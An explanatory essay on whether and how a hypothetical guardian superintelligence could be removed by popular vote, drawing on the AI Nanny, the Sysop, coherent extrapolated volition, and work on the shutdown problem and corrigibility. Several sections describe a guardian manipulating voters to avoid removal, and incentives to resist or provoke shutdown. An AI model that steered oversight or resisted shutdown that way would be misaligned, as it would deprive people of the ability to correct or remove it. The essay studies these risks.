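# Ending a Guardian Superintelligence by Popular Referendum

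## What a guardian superintelligence is and what a vote to end it would do

A guardian superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far outperforms people at most intellectual work and holds power over the whole world, but only for a limited protective purpose. Usually that purpose is to prevent catastrophes, such as an engineered plague or the launch of a hostile AI, while humanity decides what to do next. Any serious proposal for a guardian has to address how its rule would end. One possibility is a referendum, in which the people who live under the guardian vote and its rule ends if enough of them want it gone.

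No guardian superintelligence exists, and political debate is still about whether to allow superintelligence at all. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders has announced legislation for a permanent ban, making him the first prominent American politician to call for one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds no established literature on a bounded governing role for a superintelligence, and specifies such a role, which humans could dissolve and would have to reauthorize periodically. Few texts discuss ending a guardian's rule by popular vote. The idea of a guardian is older and comes mostly from two proposals, Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sysop.

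### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped organize the study of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the breadth of a human mind. He worried about the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people begin to remake the world in ways people cannot predict. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine that would delay the Singularity so that people could work out which kind they wanted.

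The argument has five premises. Nobody can feasibly halt the advance of technology. As it advances, smaller and less skilled groups can do more damage; Goertzel's example is a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training who team up with terrorists. Human institutions also become less able to watch for such threats. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably produces a good Singularity. The fifth premise is the value judgement that a permanent or very long freeze on new technology would be bad. The first four premises are reasons to build the nanny, and the fifth is why it should be temporary. Goertzel chose the metaphor with that in mind, since a nanny looks after children only until they grow up.

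He describes the machine as mildly superhuman, although his own gauge of "mildly" is that it might stand as far above humans as humans stand above apes. It would draw on powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical. It would control a huge contingent of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals, and Goertzel lists what those goals should include:

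- a strong inhibition against modifying the goals themselves;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence;
- a duty to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods such as food, water and housing;
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
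- a strong inhibition against actions whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew of the action in advance;
- a duty to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals.

Goertzel calls all this a simplified sketch and the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), allows for a much wider range of durations, from delaying the Singularity until people understand it better to forestalling it forever.

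Goertzel also answers many objections, several of which concern how the nanny's rule would end. If somebody learned to build a safe and vastly more powerful AI after only 20 years, humanity would have to wait out the other 180. He replies that people would be having a pretty good time in the interim and could be patient. If the 200 years ended with the hard problems still unsolved, he says the nanny could be launched again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control, but he does not say who would decide this. Another objection is that the developers would secretly program the nanny to obey only them, and he answers that an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely. He concedes that there is no perfect solution to the problem of specifying the nanny's goals precisely. Its duty of open-mindedness is meant to help,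 but the nanny could misread that duty too.

Another objection is that a human might see a fatal flaw soon after the launch that nobody sees today, and by then it would be too late to undo the mistake. Goertzel's entire reply is "Oops."

The answer is candid, and it reveals a gap in the design, because the listed goals offer little help to a person who has found the flaw. The handover may be two centuries away, and it would transfer power to another AI rather than back to humans. The inhibition against modifying goals makes the flaw harder to repair. The person can make a case to the nanny, which has a duty to listen, but the nanny decides whether the case is good.

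The remaining clause, about a strong majority, most resembles a referendum, but nobody votes under it. The nanny estimates what people would think of an action if they knew about it beforehand. Goertzel does not say whether staying in power counts as an action. If it does, a nanny that expected a strong majority to object to its staying would already have a strong reason to go. But the estimate would still be the nanny's own, and a machine with flawed goals may well misjudge what people want too. People who believe it has misjudged them have no further recourse.

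A vote to end the nanny would let people stop it by a count of ballots, regardless of the nanny's assessment of its own performance. Goertzel does not propose such a vote. A much shorter term, or a panel of officials with the authority to shut the system down, could serve the same purpose. A vote would correct only flaws that people can notice in time and that do not keep the nanny from obeying the result.

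### The Sysop

Ten years before Goertzel's essay, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a more ambitious protector called the Sysop, short for system operator. The Sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that reliably benefits people and does not harm them. His glossary calls the Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself."

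Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to conclude that one system should underlie everything, because he thought separate powers would end badly whether attack or defence was stronger. He starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in many independent communities called polises. If attack is stronger and each new superintelligence founds a polis on its own idea of the good, most may turn out well, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor and conquer everyone who can't hold it off. If defence is stronger, a ruling class inside a sealed polis could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could break in to stop it.

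Beyond that minimum, he meant to leave nearly everything to individuals. Each living person would receive an equal share of the Solar System (one six-billionth, given the population at the time) and could move into software, stay on Earth, or stay for a while before deciding. People could ask the Sysop for anything, including an upgrade to superintelligence, unless the request violated the rules that protected everyone else. Someone who disliked the arrangement might hardly notice it, because he could do as he pleased with his own matter until he tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. The system would then return something like an error message.

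The Sysop's limited task has no end date. On a mailing list in March 2001, Jim Fehlinger objected that forever is a long time and that the Sysop might change in some unforeseen way or go "a little dotty". He asked whether its makers could program it to stop once its clients had matured, and whether the clients could unanimously decide to leave and ditch it. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected the programmed stop. He answered that a Friendly superintelligence takes on the role because it judges that the role serves people best, and that if the arrangement broke down or proved unnecessary, it would see that and drop the role. He did not directly answer the question about a unanimous exit, which is an ending vote with the highest possible threshold.

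Yudkowsky's position is coherent if the AI really is Friendly and has better judgement than anyone else, but it gives people who doubt either condition no reason to accept it. Sandberg (2001) argued in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* that to stay ahead of a growing society, the ruler would have to process about as much information as the society itself, so either growth must stop or the system must spend most of its resources on monitoring. Some threats may be impossible to identify by any finite computation, and full security against those would mean confining humanity to a small range of possibilities. Confinement is also dangerous because the Sysop might stumble on a threat while searching for threats, and people it had kept from dispersing would die when some might otherwise have survived. Sandberg also objected to the claim that the only alternative was global death, since it closes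 off the search for others. If he is right, a guardian can become a hazard while doing exactly what its designers intended, so it should not be the only one checking for that.

### The mandate and the two kinds of vote

Both machines are guardians, meaning superintelligent AIs with worldwide power and a limited protective task. A guardian's *mandate* is the written statement of what it may do, for how long, and what ends its rule. Goertzel's list of goals is a rough mandate that gives a fairly full account of what the AI may do but is weak on what ends its rule. The Sysop has no mandate, because Yudkowsky expected the AI to work out its own role.

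A mandate can give the public a vote in two ways. In an *ending vote*, the guardian stays unless enough people vote to end its rule. In a *renewal vote*, its rule lapses unless enough people vote to continue it. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, the two votes give the same result except in a tie. They can give different results if the mandate requires more than a simple majority. Let x be the share of votes cast against the guardian, and let q, which is more than one half, be the share the winning side needs. An ending vote removes the guardian when x is at least q. A renewal vote removes it when the supporters' share, 1 − x, is less than q, or equivalently when x is greater than 1 − q. If q is 60 percent, any result between 40 and 60 percent against leaves the guardian in place under an ending vote but removes it under a renewal vote. If a war, a boycott or a dispute over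 the voter rolls prevents the vote from taking place, the guardian likewise stays under an ending vote, while its rule lapses under a renewal vote.

Neither of these is a vote on the guardian's particular plans. People might vote on whether it may close a certain class of biology laboratory, and if it lost, it would keep the laboratories open and go on ruling. Goertzel's strong-majority clause belongs with questions of that sort, at least on its most natural reading. So does an older idea that he mentions in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. In 1968 the physicist Gerald Feinberg suggested that the United Nations distribute computers around the world so that people could vote on what purpose new technology should serve. That would be a worldwide ballot about aims, with no ruler to remove. (Goertzel himself now argues for open and decentralized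 development of AI.)

A vote to create a guardian would also differ from a vote to end one. Goertzel saw two routes to installing his nanny, cooperation among the most powerful governments or a single party acting without everyone else's permission, and neither requires a referendum. If humanity did hold one, voters would have to rely on a forecast of the guardian's rule, whereas voters deciding whether to end it would have lived under it. The two votes might also involve different people. A century into the nanny's term, most voters would have been born after the launch, unless the nanny had been successful enough at abolishing involuntary death that the founders could still vote.

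### Wrongful ending and wrongful continuation

Such a vote can produce two kinds of error. A *wrongful ending* removes a guardian that was doing its job and that people still needed. A *wrongful continuation* keeps one that has failed, has gone wrong or is no longer needed.

In a hypothetical wrongful ending, a guardian in its thirtieth year has quietly stopped several attempts to build an engineered virus. Most people have never heard of these attempts, but they have noticed the surveillance and the locked laboratories, and after a generation without a disaster the precautions look absurd. They vote the guardian out. Two years later a small group finishes the virus, and no remaining institution can detect it in time. Goertzel's second and third premises describe this sort of world. The guardian's success helped mislead the voters, because people see little evidence of a catastrophe that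 has been prevented.

Goertzel's own 20-year case illustrates the other error. Researchers find a safe way forward in year 20, so the guardian is no longer needed, but it governs for another 180 years because its mandate lasts 200. Goertzel answers that life would be pleasant meanwhile, which depends on the guardian working well. The case is much worse if the guardian interprets its duty to prevent threatening technologies so broadly that it suppresses the research that would have made it unnecessary. Its term would then end with the hard problems unsolved, and Goertzel suggests launching it again in that situation.

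"Wrongful" here means mistaken about protection, which leaves open whether the voters did wrong. People might fully understand the danger and still prefer to face it under their own government. That would be a wrongful ending under this definition, though some would call it a free choice.

How much a vote matters depends on how well the guardian is aligned, that is, how closely its goals match what its makers and the public intended. A badly misaligned guardian would ignore or falsify the count, so a referendum would have no effect. Rost likewise assumes an agent that at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and regards the question of governance as moot otherwise. At the other extreme, if everyone knew for certain that the guardian was perfectly aligned, nobody would need a vote to catch its errors, although some might want one for self-government. From here on, this report assumes that the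 guardian is aligned well enough that a vote could matter, but not so certainly that nobody would want one.

That middle ground may be narrow. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. If they are right, Goertzel's fourth premise fails, and builders who could make a guardian obey a ballot might be close to not needing one. Still, builders could solve most of the problems without knowing that they had, and a public that had to take their word for it would have good reason to want a way to end the guardian. Getting such a machine to accept the result of a vote is a form of what AI researchers call the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable agent that lets people switch it off and does not try to influence whether they do.

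## Should the public hold the power to end it?

Even if the builders solve the shutdown problem, so that the guardian will obey whatever procedure its mandate names for ending its rule, they still have to choose that procedure. The four main alternatives to a public vote are a fixed term, predicted consent (the guardian's own estimate of what people would choose), a decision by a judge or small panel, and a decision by a randomly chosen citizens' assembly.

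### A fixed term

In an extreme emergency the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator, who held full authority for at most six months and was to preserve the existing constitution unchanged. Rost treats the office as the closest historical analogue to a powerful agent that accepts limits on itself. In the classic case, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once, long before the time limit. But Rost credits the office's success largely to the people around the dictator, who expected him to give the power back and could punish him if he refused. Where such conditions weakened, emergency powers tended to expand and persist.

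If the guardian's term ends on a fixed date, nobody has to assess the guardian then, so it gains nothing by misleading anyone about its record. The date also limits how long a guardian can wrongly stay in power. But the guardian stays until that date and leaves on it however it has behaved. Under a 50-year term, a guardian that goes wrong in year 3 has 47 years left, while one that is holding off an engineered plague in year 50 still has to leave. A shorter term would reduce the time a bad guardian has left, but it would more often remove a guardian that is still needed. Improving on this requires giving someone the authority to shorten or extend the term, and the mandate has to name who that is.

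### Predicted consent

The mandate could name the guardian itself. Goertzel's strong-majority clause was a crude form of this idea. Three years after describing the Sysop, Yudkowsky developed a much fuller version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out humankind's volition, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes converge. He hoped it would provide emergency first aid and give humanity a breathing space to grow up, which is close to a guardian's task.

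The AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent, and preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky demoted these weighting rules to provisional ideas before he had finished the essay. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was to stop visibly and safely instead of guessing.

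Yudkowsky's argument about voting follows from the two boxes. A ballot records people's decisions, which often conflict with their volition, or what they would want on reflection. A direct vote on the future would therefore give people many things they would come to regret, so he considers it a bad idea for now. What people want now still counts in the extrapolation, but horror that they will predictably feel later can outweigh it. As people learn and mature, the gap between decision and volition shrinks, until their direct vote can determine their volition. Power then returns to voters without a separate clause requiring it.

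If people's extrapolated wishes are against having a guardian superintelligence at all, the system replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down in an orderly way. It does not wait for them to complain, because it already takes into account the complaints it can foresee.

Predicted consent has one clear advantage over a ballot, which is that it can account for facts the public doesn't know. In the earlier example of a wrongful ending, voters removed a guardian because they had never heard of the attacks it had stopped. A guardian that correctly predicted what they would want if they knew about those attacks would have stayed. It could also resign over a failing the public had not yet discovered.

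As with Goertzel's clause, the objection is that the guardian judges its own case, and here its judgment determines whether it keeps its power. Yudkowsky also advises against letting the system argue with people or show them its internal reasoning, since they might begin to consult it instead of thinking for themselves. That may help people stay independent, but it leaves them little of the system's reasoning to check.

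Yudkowsky's own essay contains some of the best support for this objection. He writes that, among human beings, nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. A guardian that lost a referendum but stayed on because it predicted that voters would regret the result would closely resemble that politician.

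Yudkowsky replies that the rule for friends rests on two human weaknesses that an AI need not have. People are bad at extrapolating what others would want, and they have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". He also treats what people would want on reflection as a question of fact, and he would not trust any part of the system until he had seen it work better than the programmers. This is a fair answer if someone can carry out that test. Fred can check a prediction about box B by opening it, but nobody can check what humanity would want after another fifty years of growing up, so the predictions that matter most are the hardest to test.

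Current models provide a little indirect evidence. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore) cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed, and they tended to compress the world's moral diversity. A system's own values are distinct from its predictions of other people's values, and a superintelligence might predict far better than these models. Still, anyone proposing to replace voters with a model of them would have to rule out this kind of distortion.

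A mandate could require the guardian to resign if it predicted that people would reject it on reflection, without ever letting a favourable prediction cancel a vote against it. If the guardian overestimated its support, people would then be no worse off than under a mandate that used no prediction. However, the rule would add another way for a good guardian to be ended wrongly, because it might underestimate its support and resign.

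### A judge or a small panel

Yudkowsky considered an outside check, a "Last Judge" chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome the AI was going to produce and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also vote to abandon the AI, but they could not adjust the outcome to their taste, because that would amount to taking over the world. As he put it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A vote to end the guardian is similar, because it lets voters remove the guardian without letting them direct it. But Yudkowsky's off switch works only before the AI is irrevocably in motion, while the public would need one that still worked decades later.

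A judge would also have trouble telling a disastrous future from one that is only shocking. Yudkowsky imagines how Americans of 1800 would see the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A judge or an electorate that rejected every shocking future would reject moral progress too.

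The LessWrong post *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that nobody should rely on such a switch for safety, though it may be worth having. The switch might fail, or reckless people who were sure of their design might remove it. Even careful people might disable it after it had stopped several launches, if they thought it was malfunctioning and feared that a rival was about to launch something worse.

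In the post's longest example, an extrapolated mind holds the switch. The designers try to extrapolate a man named Steve, but because of a subtle mistake about what a human mind is, they extrapolate from something that is not quite Steve. The resulting mind understands everything, including the mistake. It dislikes the AI's goal but feels even more uncomfortable about vetoing a project that real humans began, so it approves. Steve would have objected if he had understood the problem, but he does not understand it. The AI has no reason to object either, since the faulty definitions determine its goal.

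A living judge avoids that failure because nobody has to construct it. But any single check, including a referendum, can still fail in more ordinary ways. If voters removed two guardians and a catastrophe followed each time, officials might well suspend the vote on the third, for reasons many people would find sensible. The post compares the off switch to a seatbelt, which helps a driver who stays careful but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

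After launch, a standing panel of experts could do some things that a mass electorate cannot. Its members could meet within the hour and read the files on the virus attempts, which nobody should publish. The panel could also be quite accurate. If each of nine members judges the guardian correctly 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

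Five people could then end the rule of the most powerful agent in the world. Anyone who wanted to remove the guardian would need to bribe or threaten only those five. The five could also demand favours from the guardian by threatening to remove it, which would let them influence its decisions as well as end its rule. Whoever appointed them would indirectly hold much of the same power.

### A citizens' assembly

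Choosing the members by lot deals with the problem of appointment. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The essay responds to the heads of leading AI companies, who had said that they favoured a slower pace but could not simply agree to slow down. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which the hunters can bring down a stag if all of them hold their positions, but one who doubts the others will chase a hare and let the stag escape. Like the hunters, the companies need assurance about one another, which requires verification and a witness that every party finds credible. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival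 if the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds they apply.

Setting the pace for human companies is different from dismissing a superintelligence, but the point about credible witnesses applies to both. An assembly that heard only the guardian's experts, and judged the guardian by standards the guardian had written, would give the public little assurance.

Landemore would use assemblies alongside voting. Her fuller plan, in the essay on everyday people, has three tiers: a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, an online deliberation among people, and then local and national assemblies, combined with referenda where possible. The results would feed into a global assembly, which she suggests the United Nations could convene. The resulting document would not be legally binding and would gain influence slowly, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. An assembly would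 need far more authority than that to end a guardian's rule.

Small assemblies on AI already exist. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to consider how their local government should use the technology. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they worked more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 of over 50 proposed recommendations. This is decent evidence that ordinary people can handle a detailed question about AI, although no superintelligence with a stake in the result was involved.

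The wording of the question matters too. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 forum post, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. It considers them poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialized knowledge and sometimes secrecy. Finding out whether a guardian's goals have drifted is mostly diagnosis. Once specialists have reported, an assembly could judge whether the guardian has kept to its mandate and whether people still accept the risk of living under it.

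Luck would also affect an assembly's verdict. Suppose that 55 percent of the public would vote to end the guardian if they had all sat through the same hearings. A random assembly of 101 people would have a majority for ending it about 84 percent of the time, and an assembly of 1,001 would have one more than 99 percent of the time. An assembly of 1,001 is practical, and it could deliberate in a way that billions of voters cannot. So if the only aim is a well-judged decision, it is unclear what a vote by everyone would add.

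### Would voters recognize a bad guardian?

One possible answer is that large numbers make for accuracy. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, proved a result now known as the jury theorem. Suppose that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

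C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as n grows.

The majority of a large group will usually be right even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If 1,001 voters are each right 52 percent of the time, about 520 of them vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority needs 501, so it is right about 90 percent of the time. With 10,001 voters, the majority is wrong less than once in 10,000 referendums. The theorem works just as strongly in reverse. If each voter is right only 48 percent of the time, the majority of 1,001 voters is right only about 10 percent of the time.

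The majority's reliability depends on the voters' independence. If all of them take their opinion from one broadcaster that is right 52 percent of the time, the majority is right 52 percent of the time, whether there are a thousand voters or a billion. Weaker influence also makes the majority less reliable. Suppose the broadcaster is right 70 percent of the time, and each voter is right 60 percent of the time when the broadcaster is right and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong. Each voter is then right 54 percent of the time overall. If 1,001 voters with that accuracy were independent, their majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Under the broadcaster's influence, it is right about 70 percent of the time, because it nearly always follows the broadcaster.

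Much of the evidence voters would use to judge a guardian would come from the guardian itself. It would run the sensors, investigate plots and report how many it had stopped. People would have some independent knowledge, mainly of how its rules had affected their own lives, and outside inspectors could supply more. Without these sources, billions of voters together might know little more about its hidden conduct than one person who watched its broadcasts closely.

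A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how much a vote could reveal. Suppose that people start with a 10 percent probability that the guardian is bad. Suppose also that voters would remove a bad guardian 60 percent of the time and a good one 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the guardian is bad, given a vote to end its rule, is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

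The vote has raised the probability from 10 percent to 57 percent. A vote to keep the guardian would have lowered it to about 4 percent.

Now suppose a bad guardian is so skilled at shaping opinion that voters remove it only 1 percent of the time. A good guardian refrains from manipulation, and its risk of removal stays at 5 percent. A vote to end the guardian then lowers the probability that it is bad from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Out of 1,000 guardians, 100 of them bad and 900 good, voters would remove 1 bad guardian and 45 good ones.

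| | Bad guardians removed | Good guardians removed | Share of removed guardians that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering of the vote | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 57% |
| Bad guardians steer the vote | 1 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 2% |

When a dishonest guardian can steer the vote, voters remove 45 honest guardians for every dishonest one, partly because the honest ones were honest. Once a dishonest guardian can push its risk of removal below the 5 percent that an honest one faces, removal becomes evidence that the guardian was honest. If both face a 5 percent risk, the result gives voters no information about which kind they have.

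The harm done by each mistake also matters. In the unsteered case, the vote is better than never removing a guardian if leaving a bad one in power does at least three quarters as much harm as removing a good one. In the steered case, leaving the bad one in power would have to do more than 45 times as much harm. Someone who expects a bad guardian to enslave humanity forever might believe that it would, but their case for the vote would then rest on a willingness to sacrifice many good guardians to remove one bad one, rather than on voters' ability to detect a bad one.

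A skilled manipulator could do the same to a panel or an assembly, perhaps more easily, since it would have fewer people to study. Only the fixed term is immune to manipulation, because it removes good and bad guardians at the same rate. The calculation is therefore a stronger reason to protect voters' sources of information and limit what the guardian may tell them than to prefer another trigger.

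### When overseers cannot judge the guardian

Voters might fail to control the guardian even if it never tried to mislead them. Rost specifies a role that can be dissolved and must be periodically reauthorized, which on paper gives people every power an advocate of referendums could ask for. Rost tests this arrangement on six dimensions, and it fails structurally on four. The six are legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether people can correct the system or shut it down), non-domination, subsidiarity (whether power stays at the lowest level that can use it effectively) and institutional resilience.

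Rost's central argument is that three of the dimensions fail together under a superintelligence, because all three depend on people's ability to judge the agent, which a radical gap in intelligence removes. People cannot accept its justifications as legitimate if they cannot follow them, cannot hold it to account if they cannot evaluate its performance, and cannot effectively contest decisions they cannot assess. A central bank may also be hard to understand, but legislators can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its officials and eventually replace them, so if one check is weak the others may still work.

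People might judge the guardian by its track record, as they judge a surgeon whose reasoning they cannot follow. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy but sees two problems. The guardian changes the world so much that nobody can say how things would have gone without it. It may also understand the measures of its success better than anyone else, and so be able to shape them. If the public wanted better measures, someone would have to judge whether they were better, and the guardian might be the only one able to do so.

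In the Bayesian example, voters who cannot judge the guardian remove good and bad ones at about the same rate, so the result gives them no evidence about whether the guardian is good. A formal right to dissolve it does not solve this problem. Rost leaves open some possible ways around it. People could restrict the guardian to areas where they can assess outcomes for themselves, or have several AI systems check one another. Research might also show that a superintelligence's reasoning is merely opaque, and that better tools could make it readable.

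Rost admits that the test takes its standards from democratic and republican theory, which may seem to settle the result in advance, but replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test. A more important limit for a vote to end the guardian is that Rost's argument concerns what people can know about it, and people can have reasons to dismiss a ruler that do not depend on assessing it accurately. Someone may grant that the guardian is probably competent and still not want to live under it.

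### Equal standing and self-rule

In *Democracy and Its Critics*, Dahl (1989) argued against "guardianship", his term for government by an elite of superior knowledge and virtue. He held that guardians would need moral knowledge of the public good, practical knowledge of how to achieve it, and the will to pursue it, and that no group of people could in practice meet these demands. A superintelligence might meet the demand for practical knowledge, so anyone using Dahl against an AI guardian has to rely on the rest of his case.

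Much of Dahl's case against guardianship still holds. *The democracy and substantive justice* (Shaveko, 2024) attributes two further arguments to him. Even rulers who know the moral truth may not act on it if the people do not control them, and only the people can say who is qualified to rule. The first argument resembles the alignment problem. Shaveko rejects both because governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, and goes on to question the moral basis of universal suffrage. But this objection mainly concerns who should govern. Voting on whether to end the system requires much less, because voters do not have to run the world's defences to decide whether to keep the system that does.

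Dahl's positive case begins with the moral judgement, assumed in *On Political Equality* (2006), that all human beings are of equal intrinsic worth and that the good of each must receive equal consideration. This alone does not establish a right to vote, since a benevolent guardian might consider everyone's good equally. Dahl saw that the difficulty is who should decide what a person's good is. People differ over how much freedom to give up for safety, and superior intelligence does not obviously settle that for them.

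In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority over everyone else, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

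The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that a majority also bosses people around, and that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reason for doing so than "because there are more of us". Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses are legitimate. He holds that expertise justifies authority only if the claim to it is generally acceptable, and Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) makes clear that the doubts of some reasonable citizens are enough to defeat that claim.

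Caplan's answer would be stronger if nobody could reasonably doubt that the guardian knew best. A superintelligence might well put its intelligence beyond dispute, but a citizen who accepts that it is far more intelligent could still reasonably doubt that it wants what people want. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's directives are useful to people only if it is easier to identify the expert, and what the expert requires, than to weigh the underlying reasons directly. A single guardian would remove the disagreement in ordinary politics about which experts to follow, but people would still have to establish that it was trustworthy.

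According to Rost's summary, the philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on *public* equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognize. A guardian could weigh everyone's interests with perfect fairness and still use a calculation that nobody understood. With a ballot, each person can see that their vote counts the same as their neighbour's. A universal vote would also add this visible equality to a citizens' assembly. Choosing members by lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a say, but if 1,001 people serve, billions of others have no part in deciding who rules them.

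These arguments support giving the public the power to end the guardian even if voters would judge it no better than a good panel, and perhaps even if they would judge it somewhat worse. But if 51 percent of voters end the guardian and an engineered plague follows, the plague will also kill people who voted to keep the guardian and children who could not vote, and their lives were of equal worth. Equal standing is a strong reason to give everyone a say in whether the guardian stays, but it does not show that a bare majority on a single day should be enough to remove everyone's protection at once.

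## Making the guardian obey the vote without steering it

An ending vote is useful only if the guardian obeys the result, whatever majority the vote requires. The guardian also has to leave the voters alone while they decide, because if it can talk nearly everyone into keeping it, it will never lose. An official declaration that the voters have ended its rule is much like a shutdown button that takes billions of people to press. Researchers have studied shutdown buttons since at least 2010, usually assuming that a few programmers would press them, and much of what they found also applies to a referendum.

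### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, and ensure that any agents it builds also obey the button. Otherwise it should pursue its ordinary goals as well as it can. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a shorter version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

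The difficulty comes from the guardian's ordinary goals, because an agent can achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running. A guardian that wants to prevent plagues expects to prevent fewer of them if it loses the vote, so it has a motive to win even if it doesn't want power for its own sake.

Suppose the guardian values staying in office at 100 and losing the vote at 0, and has a 30 percent chance of losing. A campaign would cut that chance to 10 percent but subtract 2 from the value of either outcome. The guardian's expected value is 0.7 × 100 = 70 without the campaign and 0.9 × 100 − 2 = 88 with it, so it campaigns.

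The designers could try to remove the guardian's motive to campaign by raising c, the value it places on losing the vote. The guardian then gains from the campaign only if c is below 90. But suppose it could also give up 2 units of value to raise its chance of losing from 30 to 50 percent. It would gain from doing so if c is above 110. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if it values shutdown too little, and a reason to bring it about if it values shutdown too much, perhaps by doing harm until people press the button.

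Neither campaign is worthwhile between 90 and 110, but that range depends on how much the guardian gives up by campaigning. If it gave up only 0.1 for either campaign, the safe range would shrink to 99.5–100.5. A superintelligence might persuade people with very little effort, so defeat would have to be worth almost exactly as much to it as victory.

The designers could instead penalize the guardian for deceiving or manipulating voters. Soares and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory, because the agent's goals would still favor the result that manipulation would bring, and the penalty would give it a reason to search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build a system that never searches for such methods, even if the search is likely to fail.

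### Indifference and its defect

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. This would make misbehaving only slightly harder for a superintelligence, which would just have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to being destroyed instead.

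In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent has one score, N, for its ordinary work and another, S, for shutting down properly. Applied to a referendum, the guardian receives N if voters keep it. If they end its rule, it receives S plus a correction f, which depends on the action a that it took before the vote:

f(a) = E[N | kept, a] − E[S | ended, a].

Here E means the expected value. The correction replaces the score the guardian expects from shutting down with the score it would have expected from staying. Once the result is known, the guardian cannot change f, so it scores best by shutting down properly.

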